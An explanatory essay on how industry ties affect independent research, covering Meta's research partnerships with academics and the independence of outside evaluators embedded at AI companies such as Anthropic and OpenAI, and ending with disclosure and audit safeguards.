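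The dataset covered 38 million web links that people had publicly shared more than 100 times, with counts of the people who had viewed, clicked or shared each one. Facebook protected individuals with *differential privacy*, a technique that adds random errors to the counts so that nobody can deduce what any one person did. If 1,000 people in some group clicked on a link, the dataset might list 1,012. King and Persily compared this to having a large sample instead of the whole population. The errors make results less certain and can hide small groups.

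In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US data it had given researchers left out everyone with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the remaining half had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. Researchers who thought the data covered all US users had therefore studied only the more politically engaged ones.

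In an addendum to an earlier article, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured how much this mattered. Fake news made up an estimated 10% of clicks in December 2018 in the original data and 7% in the corrected data. In a representative panel from the research firm Nielsen, the figure was only 2.5%. The remaining gap came mainly from the rule that kept only widely shared links, because people are more likely to publicly share the fake stories they see than the other links they see.

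The error was very probably an accident, because it made Facebook look worse than it was. But researchers had already used the data for about two years. Allen and colleagues' earlier article had contained a clue, since they had got 10% from Facebook's data and 7% from two similar calculations based on Nielsen's. They could notice the difference only because they had a source that Facebook didn't control.

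### The terms of the 2020 election study

Meta's study of the 2020 US election was more ambitious because it let academics test what happened when the company changed people's feeds. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, King and Persily recommended professors Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to Meta. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more academics.

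One of the project's later papers, Allcott and Gentzkow's team's *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, describes most of the terms:

| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection. Foundations and universities paid for the academics' assistants and time away from teaching. |
| Who designed the studies? | Meta's researchers and the academics together. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan. |
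| Who held the data? | Meta held the raw data and wrote the code that turned them into usable variables. The academics reviewed and approved the code. |
| Who wrote the papers? | The academics, with comments from Meta's researchers. The lead academics had the last word on the text and on publication. |

The academics took no money from Meta for the study, but six of the 17, including Stroud and Tucker, disclosed that they had previously received research grants from the company. Stroud had also done paid consulting for it.

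Refusing Meta's money also left the 2020 team dependent on the company's staff to handle the raw data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them do this themselves. The 2020 team refused to become employees, so they had to watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers worked with the raw records.

The team also *preregistered* its studies, documenting its hypotheses and tests before it had the results. This stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the most convenient one. It protects equally against bias from academics who are hostile to the company and from a company that is nervous about the findings.

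### What the first experiments found

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Three reported experiments, and the fourth described how far liberals and conservatives saw different political news. These are the main results of the three experiments and of the later one on advertising:

| What Meta changed for some users | Effect on what they saw or knew | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
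| Showed posts in reverse chronological order | More content from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
| Removed reshared posts | Less knowledge of the news | No significant change |
| Cut content from like-minded sources | More engagement with the like-minded content that remained | No measurable change |
| Removed political advertisements for six weeks | No detectable change in political knowledge | No detectable change |

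In the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics concluded in their own summary that algorithms are extremely influential in what people experience on the platforms, but that changing them for these participants hadn't swayed political attitudes.

Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization or have "meaningful effects" on political attitudes. The word "alone" makes the first claim easy to defend, since few serious critics blame social media for everything. The second claim goes beyond what short experiments can show. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the academics, told Hendrix and Barrett for *The Politics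 of Social Media Research* (2024) that nobody can roll back the clock and observe a world without Facebook. In such a world, newspapers and politicians might also have behaved differently.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes this argument more generally. Summaries of the literature tend to trust randomized experiments over observational studies, but experiments also rest on assumptions, and these can fail on social media when the question is about a whole society. Messing, a researcher at New York University, added in a letter to *Science* that the algorithms that recommend friends, pages and groups may divide people before the feed ranks anything. These objections limit what we can learn from the experiments, but they would also apply to experiments run without a company.

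The academics could protect their papers from Meta, but not the public's first impression of them. Science headlined its package of papers "Wired to Split". According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Meta asked the journal to add a question mark, and the journal refused. Meta had also wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected.

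### Independence by permission

The project's official observer, or *rapporteur*, was Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Wagner sat in on 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and conducted 41 interviews with the researchers and staff. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) asked Wagner to explain the verdict he had published in *Science*, that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future research because "it was independence by permission from Meta." The academics controlled the analysis and the conclusions, but only within limits that Meta set.

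Some academics wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarization, but Meta only allowed them to remove or alter existing parts of Facebook. They could therefore learn whether people were better off without reshared posts, but not whether a better design was possible.

Another problem was whether the academics knew what to ask for. One team requested data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic said it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Another team on the project turned out to be using a different kind of network data. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything else.

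Meta also guided the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The academics agreed, and there was a good practical reason to do so, since the experiments were the quickest to analyse. Whatever Meta's motive, the first headlines suggested that Facebook hadn't ruined politics, and only one more of the 16 planned papers had appeared a year later.

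A company can also decline to give permission again. Meta said it had no plans to allow another wave of election research in 2024. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, called the experiments "simply beautiful" but doubted that anyone could repeat them, because the company's attitude, Facebook and Instagram had all changed. Unless they are repeated, it is hard to know whether the results from late 2020 apply to any other time.

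### The 63 emergency changes

The sharpest dispute is about *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared people who saw a chronological feed with people who kept Facebook's ordinary algorithm. Around the election on 3 November, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" (emergency) changes to the algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group therefore did not have the ordinary algorithm for the whole experiment.

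In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the article hadn't reported these changes and estimated their effect with the Social Science One dataset. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021, when Meta ended the measures. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, so the emergency changes might explain much of that gap.

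A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose untrustworthy sources supplied 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed, and so about 59 in the algorithmic feed. If the measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout, it would have been about 78 without them:

59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

The gap would then be 22% instead of 41%. But only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after election day. If the measures worked only on those days, the gap without them would be about 32%. In both cases, the algorithm would still show people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would, but by a smaller margin.

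Even this range is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues compared periods before and after the election instead of randomly chosen groups, so other events could have contributed to the drop. They also rated the trustworthiness of news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post from a user with two or more reports as untrustworthy.

The result on attitudes is harder to adjust. The experiment mostly compared the emergency version of the algorithm with a chronological feed, so it can't rule out that the ordinary algorithm makes people more hostile. If the emergency version doesn't have that effect, the experiment would find no difference between the two feeds.

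Graham (2024), in *Is big tech harming society?*, reports that the study's authors accepted in reply that other changes to the algorithm could have led to other results, but stood by their findings. Their comparison of a chronological feed with the feed people actually had that autumn was valid. But most readers wanted to know about Facebook's normal feed, and couldn't tell that they were reading about an unusual one.

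Meta said it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. Either the researchers should have reported them, or Meta let its partners publish an incomplete description of their own experiment. *Science* thought the omission serious enough to publish an editorial warning that the changes may have affected the conclusions, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

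There's no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to act during a disputed election. Bagchi and colleagues say only that a company that knows it is being studied could conceivably do this. Preregistration wouldn't prevent it, because the plan binds only the researchers. Outsiders may not detect such changes next time either. The dataset ends in October 2022, according to a copy of Meta's data catalogue that GESIS saved in August 2026, so nobody could use it to make the same check on a study of the 2024 election.

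### Who controlled the variables?

In 2025 the argument moved to the team's measurements. Krause and colleagues wrote in the journal *PNAS* that recent research had granted "industry partners control over the coding of variables." González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two members of the 2020 team, objected in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies have too much power over access to data, but strongly rejected that description of the research and the suggestion that it served to absolve the platforms.

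*Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that academics make their findings hard to replicate when they use a platform's own categories and classifiers (software that sorts posts into types, such as political and non-political). Reviewers can't judge this practice if the academics don't disclose it. The reply also criticizes the silence about the break-glass measures.

"Control" is too strong a word. The academics reviewed and approved Meta's code, and could insist on a different analysis. But without the raw data, they couldn't check the underlying records. Guess and colleagues could decide that two reports made a user untrustworthy, for instance, but they couldn't look up the posts to see whether the reports were right. The dispute would be easier to settle if Meta let outsiders label a random sample of posts by hand and published how often its classifiers matched those labels.

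### Teenagers' well-being without the content

Meta's partnership with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organization that promotes transparent research, avoids some of these problems. In the Center for Open Science's *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being*, it invited academics to study how Instagram relates to the social and emotional health of teenagers and young adults. The pilot uses *Registered Reports*, a stronger form of preregistration in which reviewers judge a study before it happens:

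1. Researchers submit a one-page proposal. Eligible proposals that interest the editors go into a lottery.
2. The winners write a full plan, which independent reviewers assess. If the editors accept it, they commit to publishing the results whatever they are.
3. Meta decides which of the requested data it will share, without knowing who is asking or what they want to test.
4. The researchers recruit participants, who agree to let Meta share their data.
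5. Reviewers check that the finished report followed the plan.

Meta doesn't choose the researchers or analyse anything, and it pays neither the researchers nor the four academic editors. But it gave the center a grant to run the pilot, under an agreement with confidentiality terms. The center plans to publish each data request with Meta's answer. This is an improvement on 2020, because readers could see what Meta refused instead of learning about it from a remark after publication.

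The main weakness is the data. Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026) lists the data researchers can get, including when participants opened the app, how long they stayed, what type of post they viewed, and when they liked something or sent a message. Meta withholds account names, demographic details, the text and images of posts, the content of advertisements, and anything it has inferred about users or content. Each consent covers at most 30 days, so researchers running a longer study have to ask participants for consent again every month.

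A researcher can therefore learn that a 15-year-old watched short videos for two hours after midnight, but not whether the videos were about football or starvation diets. Researchers could not use these data to repeat Meta's leaked comparison of how much "eating disorder adjacent content" different teenagers saw. If the teenager and a parent have consented, privacy is a weak reason to withhold even a simple label such as "dieting" from researchers. Researchers could ask participants for screenshots, but these would miss much of what the participants saw.

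After a study is published, only three other teams may check its results, and they must do so within three years and inside a secure online workspace. According to the guide, a third attempt can break a tie if the first two disagree. This is enough to catch a calculation error, but the teams may only reproduce the original results, so nobody can use the data to study a question the original researchers overlooked.

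The pilot is still running. The Center for Open Science's *Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* lists four studies, at Stanford, Carleton, Princeton and the University of Adelaide, fewer than the five to seven planned. The center is publishing each study's research plan as reviewers accept it.

### Which safeguards met which threats

| Safeguard | Threat it answered | Threat it left |
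|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Researchers choose an analysis after seeing the results | The company changes the product during the study |
| Academics' final say | The company blocks or rewrites a finding | The company limits the data and publicizes its own reading |
| Unpaid academics | Payment influences the conclusions | Researchers still depend on the company for access |
| Company blind to proposals | The company refuses data to its critics | The company refuses the same data to everyone |

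The final say was probably the most valuable of these. It let the 2020 team publish a possible effect on votes, which Meta had no reason to advertise. Preregistration made that result more credible, because readers could see that neither side had chosen the test once the results were in.

Working unpaid did less to protect the researchers' independence. For an academic, exclusive data and several papers in *Science* can be worth more than a consulting fee, and a researcher who wants to be invited again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The rule against payment also excludes some researchers. Wagner noted that many in other countries couldn't afford to forgo the money and pay for their own assistants and publicity. The rule is still worth having when academics can afford it, because payment would have given critics an easy reason to dismiss the results.

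A partnership can therefore produce findings that the company didn't dictate, but only on questions the company agreed to and with data it supplied. None of the four safeguards would have revealed the missing half of Facebook's users or the 63 changes. An outsider with other data noticed signs of the missing users. The academics could easily have reported the 63 changes if Meta had been required to give them a dated log of changes to the feed and let them publish it.

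Researchers can run some experiments without the company. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) describes a commentary by Tucker, who had co-led the Meta study, and Jenny Allen on research that re-ranked people's feeds independently of the platform. According to the research paper's title, the re-ranking altered *affective polarization*, meaning hostility towards the other party. This approach lets researchers test designs that a company would refuse to try, though they still can't see the company's internal records.

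## Are the outside evaluators of AI companies independent?

Researchers can re-rank a feed without the company's help because the feed appears on users' screens, but they can't see how an AI company trains a model or what its staff let the model do before release. AI companies have therefore begun to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues for them on the grounds that the risks of the most advanced ("frontier") models depend on how developers use and govern them internally, while outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces.

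Embedded evaluation became a practice within a few months. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had started work on those terms. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that they would get only the access each project needed, less than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

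Governments want to rely on such evaluators too. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that California has passed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators. The European Union's AI Office used the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) to seek experts' advice on what independence should require.

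### Five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published its own answer on 18 September. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini and, according to Johnson, the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They asked for at least the following:

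1. Evaluators are "meaningfully independent", have full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
2. Each company admits several organizations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
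4. The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators can count on staying funded if they publish them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

The first condition requires, at minimum, that AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or give it any payment or reward that depends on its findings. These requirements rule out the most obvious conflicts, but a company could still pay the evaluator a flat fee. They also don't cover the evaluator's donors, or where its staff used to work and hope to work next.

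### Ties at one remove

An evaluator can get money from people with a stake in a company even if the company pays it nothing. Suppose an early investor gives a foundation $1 billion of shares in an AI company, and the foundation gives an evaluator $10 million a year. If a damning report lowers the company's value by 1%, the foundation loses $10 million, as much as the year's grant. The evaluator's staff may not know what the foundation owns.

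Selling the shares would remove that incentive, but the foundation might still prefer to fund people who share its founder's view of AI. That would be industrial selection by a foundation instead of a company.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who also led the count of industry ties in social media research, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum's members have many such ties. He mapped the links between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move among all three. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy before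 co-founding Guidelight, a member of the Forum.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator was "Cleaner Futures". Most would rightly be suspicious. But a map of links doesn't show how much money passed along each link or whether it changed a finding. A career like Hedley's is also ambiguous, because people leave companies they admire as well as companies they have come to distrust.

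### METR's test, applied to METR

METR is a good organization to examine because it publishes a list of donors and a conflict-of-interest policy. The policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, asks staff to write down the potential conflicts and contributions of everyone working on an assessment, and then to consider whether a reasonable person unconnected with METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if all of this were published.

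The wording covers only staff. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to donors, which seems fair, since a reader who worries about an evaluator's friends will also worry about who pays its salaries. Here is how METR does on the main ties that are public:

| Tie | Likely effect on a reasonable outsider's trust |
|---|---|
| METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies | None, or an increase |
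| AI companies give it free use of their models | Small for testing, larger for other work |
| It received $10 million from a programme funded by a charity whose main donors invested in Anthropic | Depends on its share of the budget |
| Some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees | Moderate |
| One person assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there | Large |

The free use comes as *tokens*, the units of text that models process and companies charge for. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. METR has to use a model to test it, so free tokens for testing are no great concern. But free tokens for its other work save it money, and a company could stop providing them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, estimates that the free tokens are worth millions of dollars and says that METR can't call itself financially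 independent while accepting them.

Gyges also traced the $10 million to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which had received the money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that RAND would pass the money to METR, but admits having no proof.

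Coefficient Giving discourages its staff from joining the boards of groups it funds and restricts their personal investments. Those rules limit what the people choosing grants can gain, but they don't affect the donors' own investments. METR doesn't name RAND in its list of supporters, although it says there are "many others". Under its confidentiality policy, it may also restrict information about funding and relationships with AI companies (METR, 2026). A donor may have a good reason to stay anonymous, but outsiders can't be sure they know about every important tie.

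METR itself has disclosed the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer for the finished investigation, but METR now has new assessments to do at OpenAI, and it would need to consider again whether there is a conflict if the same investigator worked on them.

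The job discussions are the most serious problem, because someone who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy it. METR disclosed the discussions in its report, as its policy requires for conflicts it hasn't removed. The disclosure lets readers discount the assessment but gives them no reason to trust it. So METR passes its own test on company payments and probably fails it on the job discussions, unless the person in those discussions contributed very little. Whether it passes on donors depends on amounts and shareholdings that METR's public list doesn't include.

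### Gaps in the written standard

The Forum also has a 19-page standard, AEF-1, which the signatories cited as an example of suitable terms. Members pointed it out to Bak-Coleman after the first article. Bak-Coleman responded in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), arguing that the standard's checklist is weaker than ordinary academic rules.

The checklist question is whether evaluators "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, so METR could truthfully answer "no" about the person discussing a job with Anthropic. The question also doesn't cover people who have just left such a company. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on a May 2026 report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. The journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

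Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment to continue. Bak-Coleman notes that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

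A tie to a rival could make an evaluator too harsh, but Goodfire also has reasons to please OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly said no, which suggests its owners weren't trying to sell.

AEF-1 does have a general rule that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and an honest evaluator would take that to include a job offer. But people can misread general rules without noticing, as the undeclared ties in social media research suggest. A specific question about the last four years would be harder to misread.

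### What the evaluators say in reply

One reply is that hardly anyone else can do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that many of the relevant details should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expert judgement, so public transparency alone can't replace expert auditors.

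This explains why the conflicts arise, but doesn't make them harmless. Medicine also has few experts, many with ties to drug companies. According to Bak-Coleman, when American heart associations write treatment guidelines, they let a panelist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could similarly ask a former OpenAI employee to explain OpenAI's systems and have someone else write the conclusions.

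Bak-Coleman also expected the reply that former employees have sold their shares and some investors have moved theirs into charitable vehicles. He answered that the structure matters more than any individual. That answer is too quick, because a reasonable outsider would want to know whether an evaluator will lose money if a company's value falls, and a former employee who has sold everything won't. But selling shares doesn't end friendships at the company or the hope of returning to it. Moving shares to a charity prevents the donor from profiting, but if the charity keeps them, its budget still depends on their price.

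METR's best reply to doubts about its independence is its published work. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and said it didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

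Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But the review found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR told the public that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey, which an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do. The reviews show that METR will criticize a company's reasoning and contradict it on a specific point. They don't show what METR would do with a finding that could stop a product launch, because in both cases it agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, which may have been correct.

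### More access, less to show

The terms of publication matter as much as the evaluator's character. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they knew fewer of its secrets.

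Deeper access gave METR more evidence that it couldn't publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that there were redactions, and describe in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

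Anthropic's reason is plausible, and nothing suggests that it was hiding bad news. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where it mattered most. They don't need to trust an outside test of a public model as much, because someone else can repeat it. Evaluators' independence becomes more important as they see more that they can't publish.

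Apollo Research has negotiated more detailed terms for its six-person team at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that information is missing, but an employee's warning could still go unpublished.

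### Biased, or just not trusted?

Bias in an evaluator can go unnoticed, and people may not believe an honest one, so studying bias and trust requires different evidence. To look for bias, several evaluators with different funders could assess the same model separately, and outsiders could check whether those close to the company were more lenient. The Forum's second condition would make this possible, provided the evaluators reached their conclusions before comparing them. To measure trust, researchers would have to show members of the public the full list of ties and ask whether they believed the assessment.

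Bak-Coleman is concerned with both problems, but his evidence bears mainly on trust. He shows that the ties exist and that similar ties would look bad in another industry, but he doesn't identify a finding that an evaluator softened.

METR's critics also suspect it of opposite faults. Gyges worries that friendships and money make it too gentle with Anthropic. Others distrust it because of its links to effective altruism, a movement whose members often take AI catastrophe very seriously, and presumably expect it to exaggerate the danger. METR can't be both too soft and too alarmist about the same finding, but people who hold either suspicion have a reason to ignore the report.

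Distrust of the evaluators does harm even if they are scrupulous. If METR warned that a model was dangerous and the company disagreed, the warning would matter only if officials and the public believed METR. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives already think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Gyges points out that a bank can't send its government supervisor away, which gives the supervisor an advantage METR lacks.

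### Present harms and long-term risks

Philanthropy also affects which dangers researchers study. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research says that funding is moving from the harms AI does now, such as biased decisions and disinformation, to "long-term, speculative threats". It attributes this to US government cuts to grants and to foundations' fear of lawsuits or other retaliation from the Trump administration if they fund work on disinformation or discrimination. It says the remaining funders are increasingly people close to Silicon Valley, who are more interested in preventing distant catastrophes than in questioning the companies' dominance.

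The coalition's announcement gives no amounts, and without them we can't tell a shift from growth. Suppose funders gave $60 million to research on present harms and $40 million to research on long-term risks last year. These are two ways the present-harm share could fall from 60% to 30%:

| | Present harms | Long-term risks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | $60 million | $140 million | Nobody working on present harms lost money |
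| Shift | $30 million | $70 million | Research on present harms lost half its funding |

The coalition's members describe real cuts, which fit the second row better. But those cuts came from government, and the new money for long-term risks may come from donors who would never have funded work on discrimination. Only a list of grants by funder, year and topic could settle this. The coalition is raising money for itself, so it has an interest in the answer, as do METR and its donors.

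People who fund work on long-term risks have a serious argument. METR says that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, possibly too fast for anyone to respond, so the world needs warnings beforehand. Nobody could remedy a permanent loss of control, whereas a court can compensate someone who was denied a loan because of biased software. Even an unlikely danger can justify the money. If a $10 million grant reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in a million, it would save 1,000 lives on average, at $10,000 each.

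The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. If the true figure is one in a billion, each life saved costs $10 million. But a researcher who tests loan software can count the people it wrongly rejects and check whether a repair helped. This difference is a good reason to fund both kinds of work, but not to dismiss the larger danger as "speculative", because a danger that is hard to measure can still be real.

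The two kinds of work also overlap. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, has tested how chatbots behave in conversations about mental health, work that concerns a present harm. Buolamwini, best known for measuring bias in face analysis, signed the Forum's letter alongside people who worry mainly about catastrophe. The signatories also wanted embedded evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm.

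So far, though, the new access favours some research topics over others. OpenAI says that its first embedded assessments focus on alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. GovAI recommends starting with alignment and with the monitoring and security of AI agents inside the company. These priorities are sensible for anyone worried about losing control of AI, but a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot treats job applicants fairly will probably still have to test it from outside.

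## Which safeguards protect independence, and what do they cost?

Researchers who study hiring software can sometimes work with the company's cooperation. For an article published in 2021, a team from Northeastern University audited Pymetrics, a company whose software compares job applicants' test results with those of an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics showed the team its source code, paid for the audit and set its scope. The team reported that the software met the American "four-fifths" guideline, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. For example, if half of the men pass, at least 40% of the women should pass.

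The article appeared at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a main venue for research on the ethics of computing. Four of its eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including the chief executive, who was listed last. The article disclosed these ties, but Pymetrics still advertised its product as "independently audited".

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) uses the audit to argue that disclosure isn't enough. FAccT's reviewers judge papers without seeing the authors' names, so they may not have known who paid. An employer who saw only the advertisement would have had to find the article to learn about the ties. Young and colleagues don't identify an error in the audit, and the article says that Pymetrics didn't materially alter its methods or results. They worry that the team would probably not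 have submitted an unfavourable result. That is a guess, but disclosure tends to raise such doubts without settling them.

Critics and conference organizers have proposed or tried several other safeguards, and each deals with only part of the problem:

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it leaves | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers mistaking a tied study for an independent one | Industrial selection | Authors |
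| Journal audits | Undeclared ties | Ties with no public record | Journals |
| Recusal of editors | Editors judging their friends' or funders' work | Authors' choices before they submit | Editors without ties, who do more work |
| Ethics review of company experiments | Risky experiments and, with a public register, hidden failures | Experiments the company never tries to publish | Companies |
| Pooled funds | Sponsors choosing which speaker or project to support | Dependence on the total, and company staff in organizing roles | Sponsors, who get less for their money |
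| Public money | The need for company grants | Lack of company data, and political pressure | Taxpayers |
| Refusing company money | Fear of losing a company's support | Company support for everyone else | Researchers who lose money, data or jobs |

### Why full disclosure leaves industrial selection untouched

Many journals already ask authors to declare competing interests, but authors often don't. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that fewer than half of the social media papers with disclosable ties revealed them, and saw no clear sign that the rate was improving. Authors with ten years of industry ties were only slightly more likely to declare them than authors with one year, and the difference could have been due to chance. Some authors may misunderstand the rules. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* mentions several who acknowledged a company's funding but declared no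 competing interests in the same paper.

Suppose everyone complied. In the invented example of ten laboratories studying an app, a company cut the share of papers reporting harm from 55% to 42.5% by tripling the output of the five laboratories whose method found harm less often.

If all 30 papers from the funded laboratories honestly declared their funding, a reader who ignored the declarations would still find that 42.5% of papers report harm. A reader who excluded every paper with a tie would be left with ten, of which eight (80%) report harm. Neither reader would get back to 55%, because the declarations don't show how many papers the funded laboratories would have published without the money.

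Declarations also cover only recent years, with *Nature* asking about the previous three, *PNAS* four and *Science* five. A laboratory that expanded with company money can win a public grant, wait a few years and truthfully declare nothing, while keeping the staff and reputation that the company paid for.

Disclosure is still worth requiring, because it takes little effort and other safeguards depend on it. An editor, for example, can't step aside over a conflict that nobody knows about. But readers also need to know how much weight to give a disclosed tie. Young and colleagues disclose a social relationship with the founder of a Pymetrics competitor, but readers can't tell from this whether their criticism is fair.

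### Checking the declarations

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* recommends that journals search past papers for undeclared ties instead of relying on authors to declare them, and that journals share a database of interests. It also suggests retracting papers whose authors fail to disclose. This seems too harsh for most cases. A retraction normally warns readers not to rely on a finding, and an undeclared joint paper with a Google engineer is no reason for such a warning. A correction would be enough unless the authors deliberately hid the tie.

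Bak-Coleman and colleagues' study was in effect a trial of such an audit. It found many undeclared ties, but an audit can also miss a lot of funding. For academic editors, the team could compare published funding statements and companies' lists of award winners with the editors' own CVs. The statements and lists revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. An audit that relied on them would miss a smaller share of people than of years, because one recorded grant is enough to show that someone has a tie.

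Companies know whom they pay, so they could supply a more complete list. American law already requires drug companies to report their payments to doctors. Young and colleagues suggest a registry of funding for the whole of computing, covering laboratories and departments as well as individuals. A registry would help students in particular, because universities often pool money and students may not know who is paying for their project.

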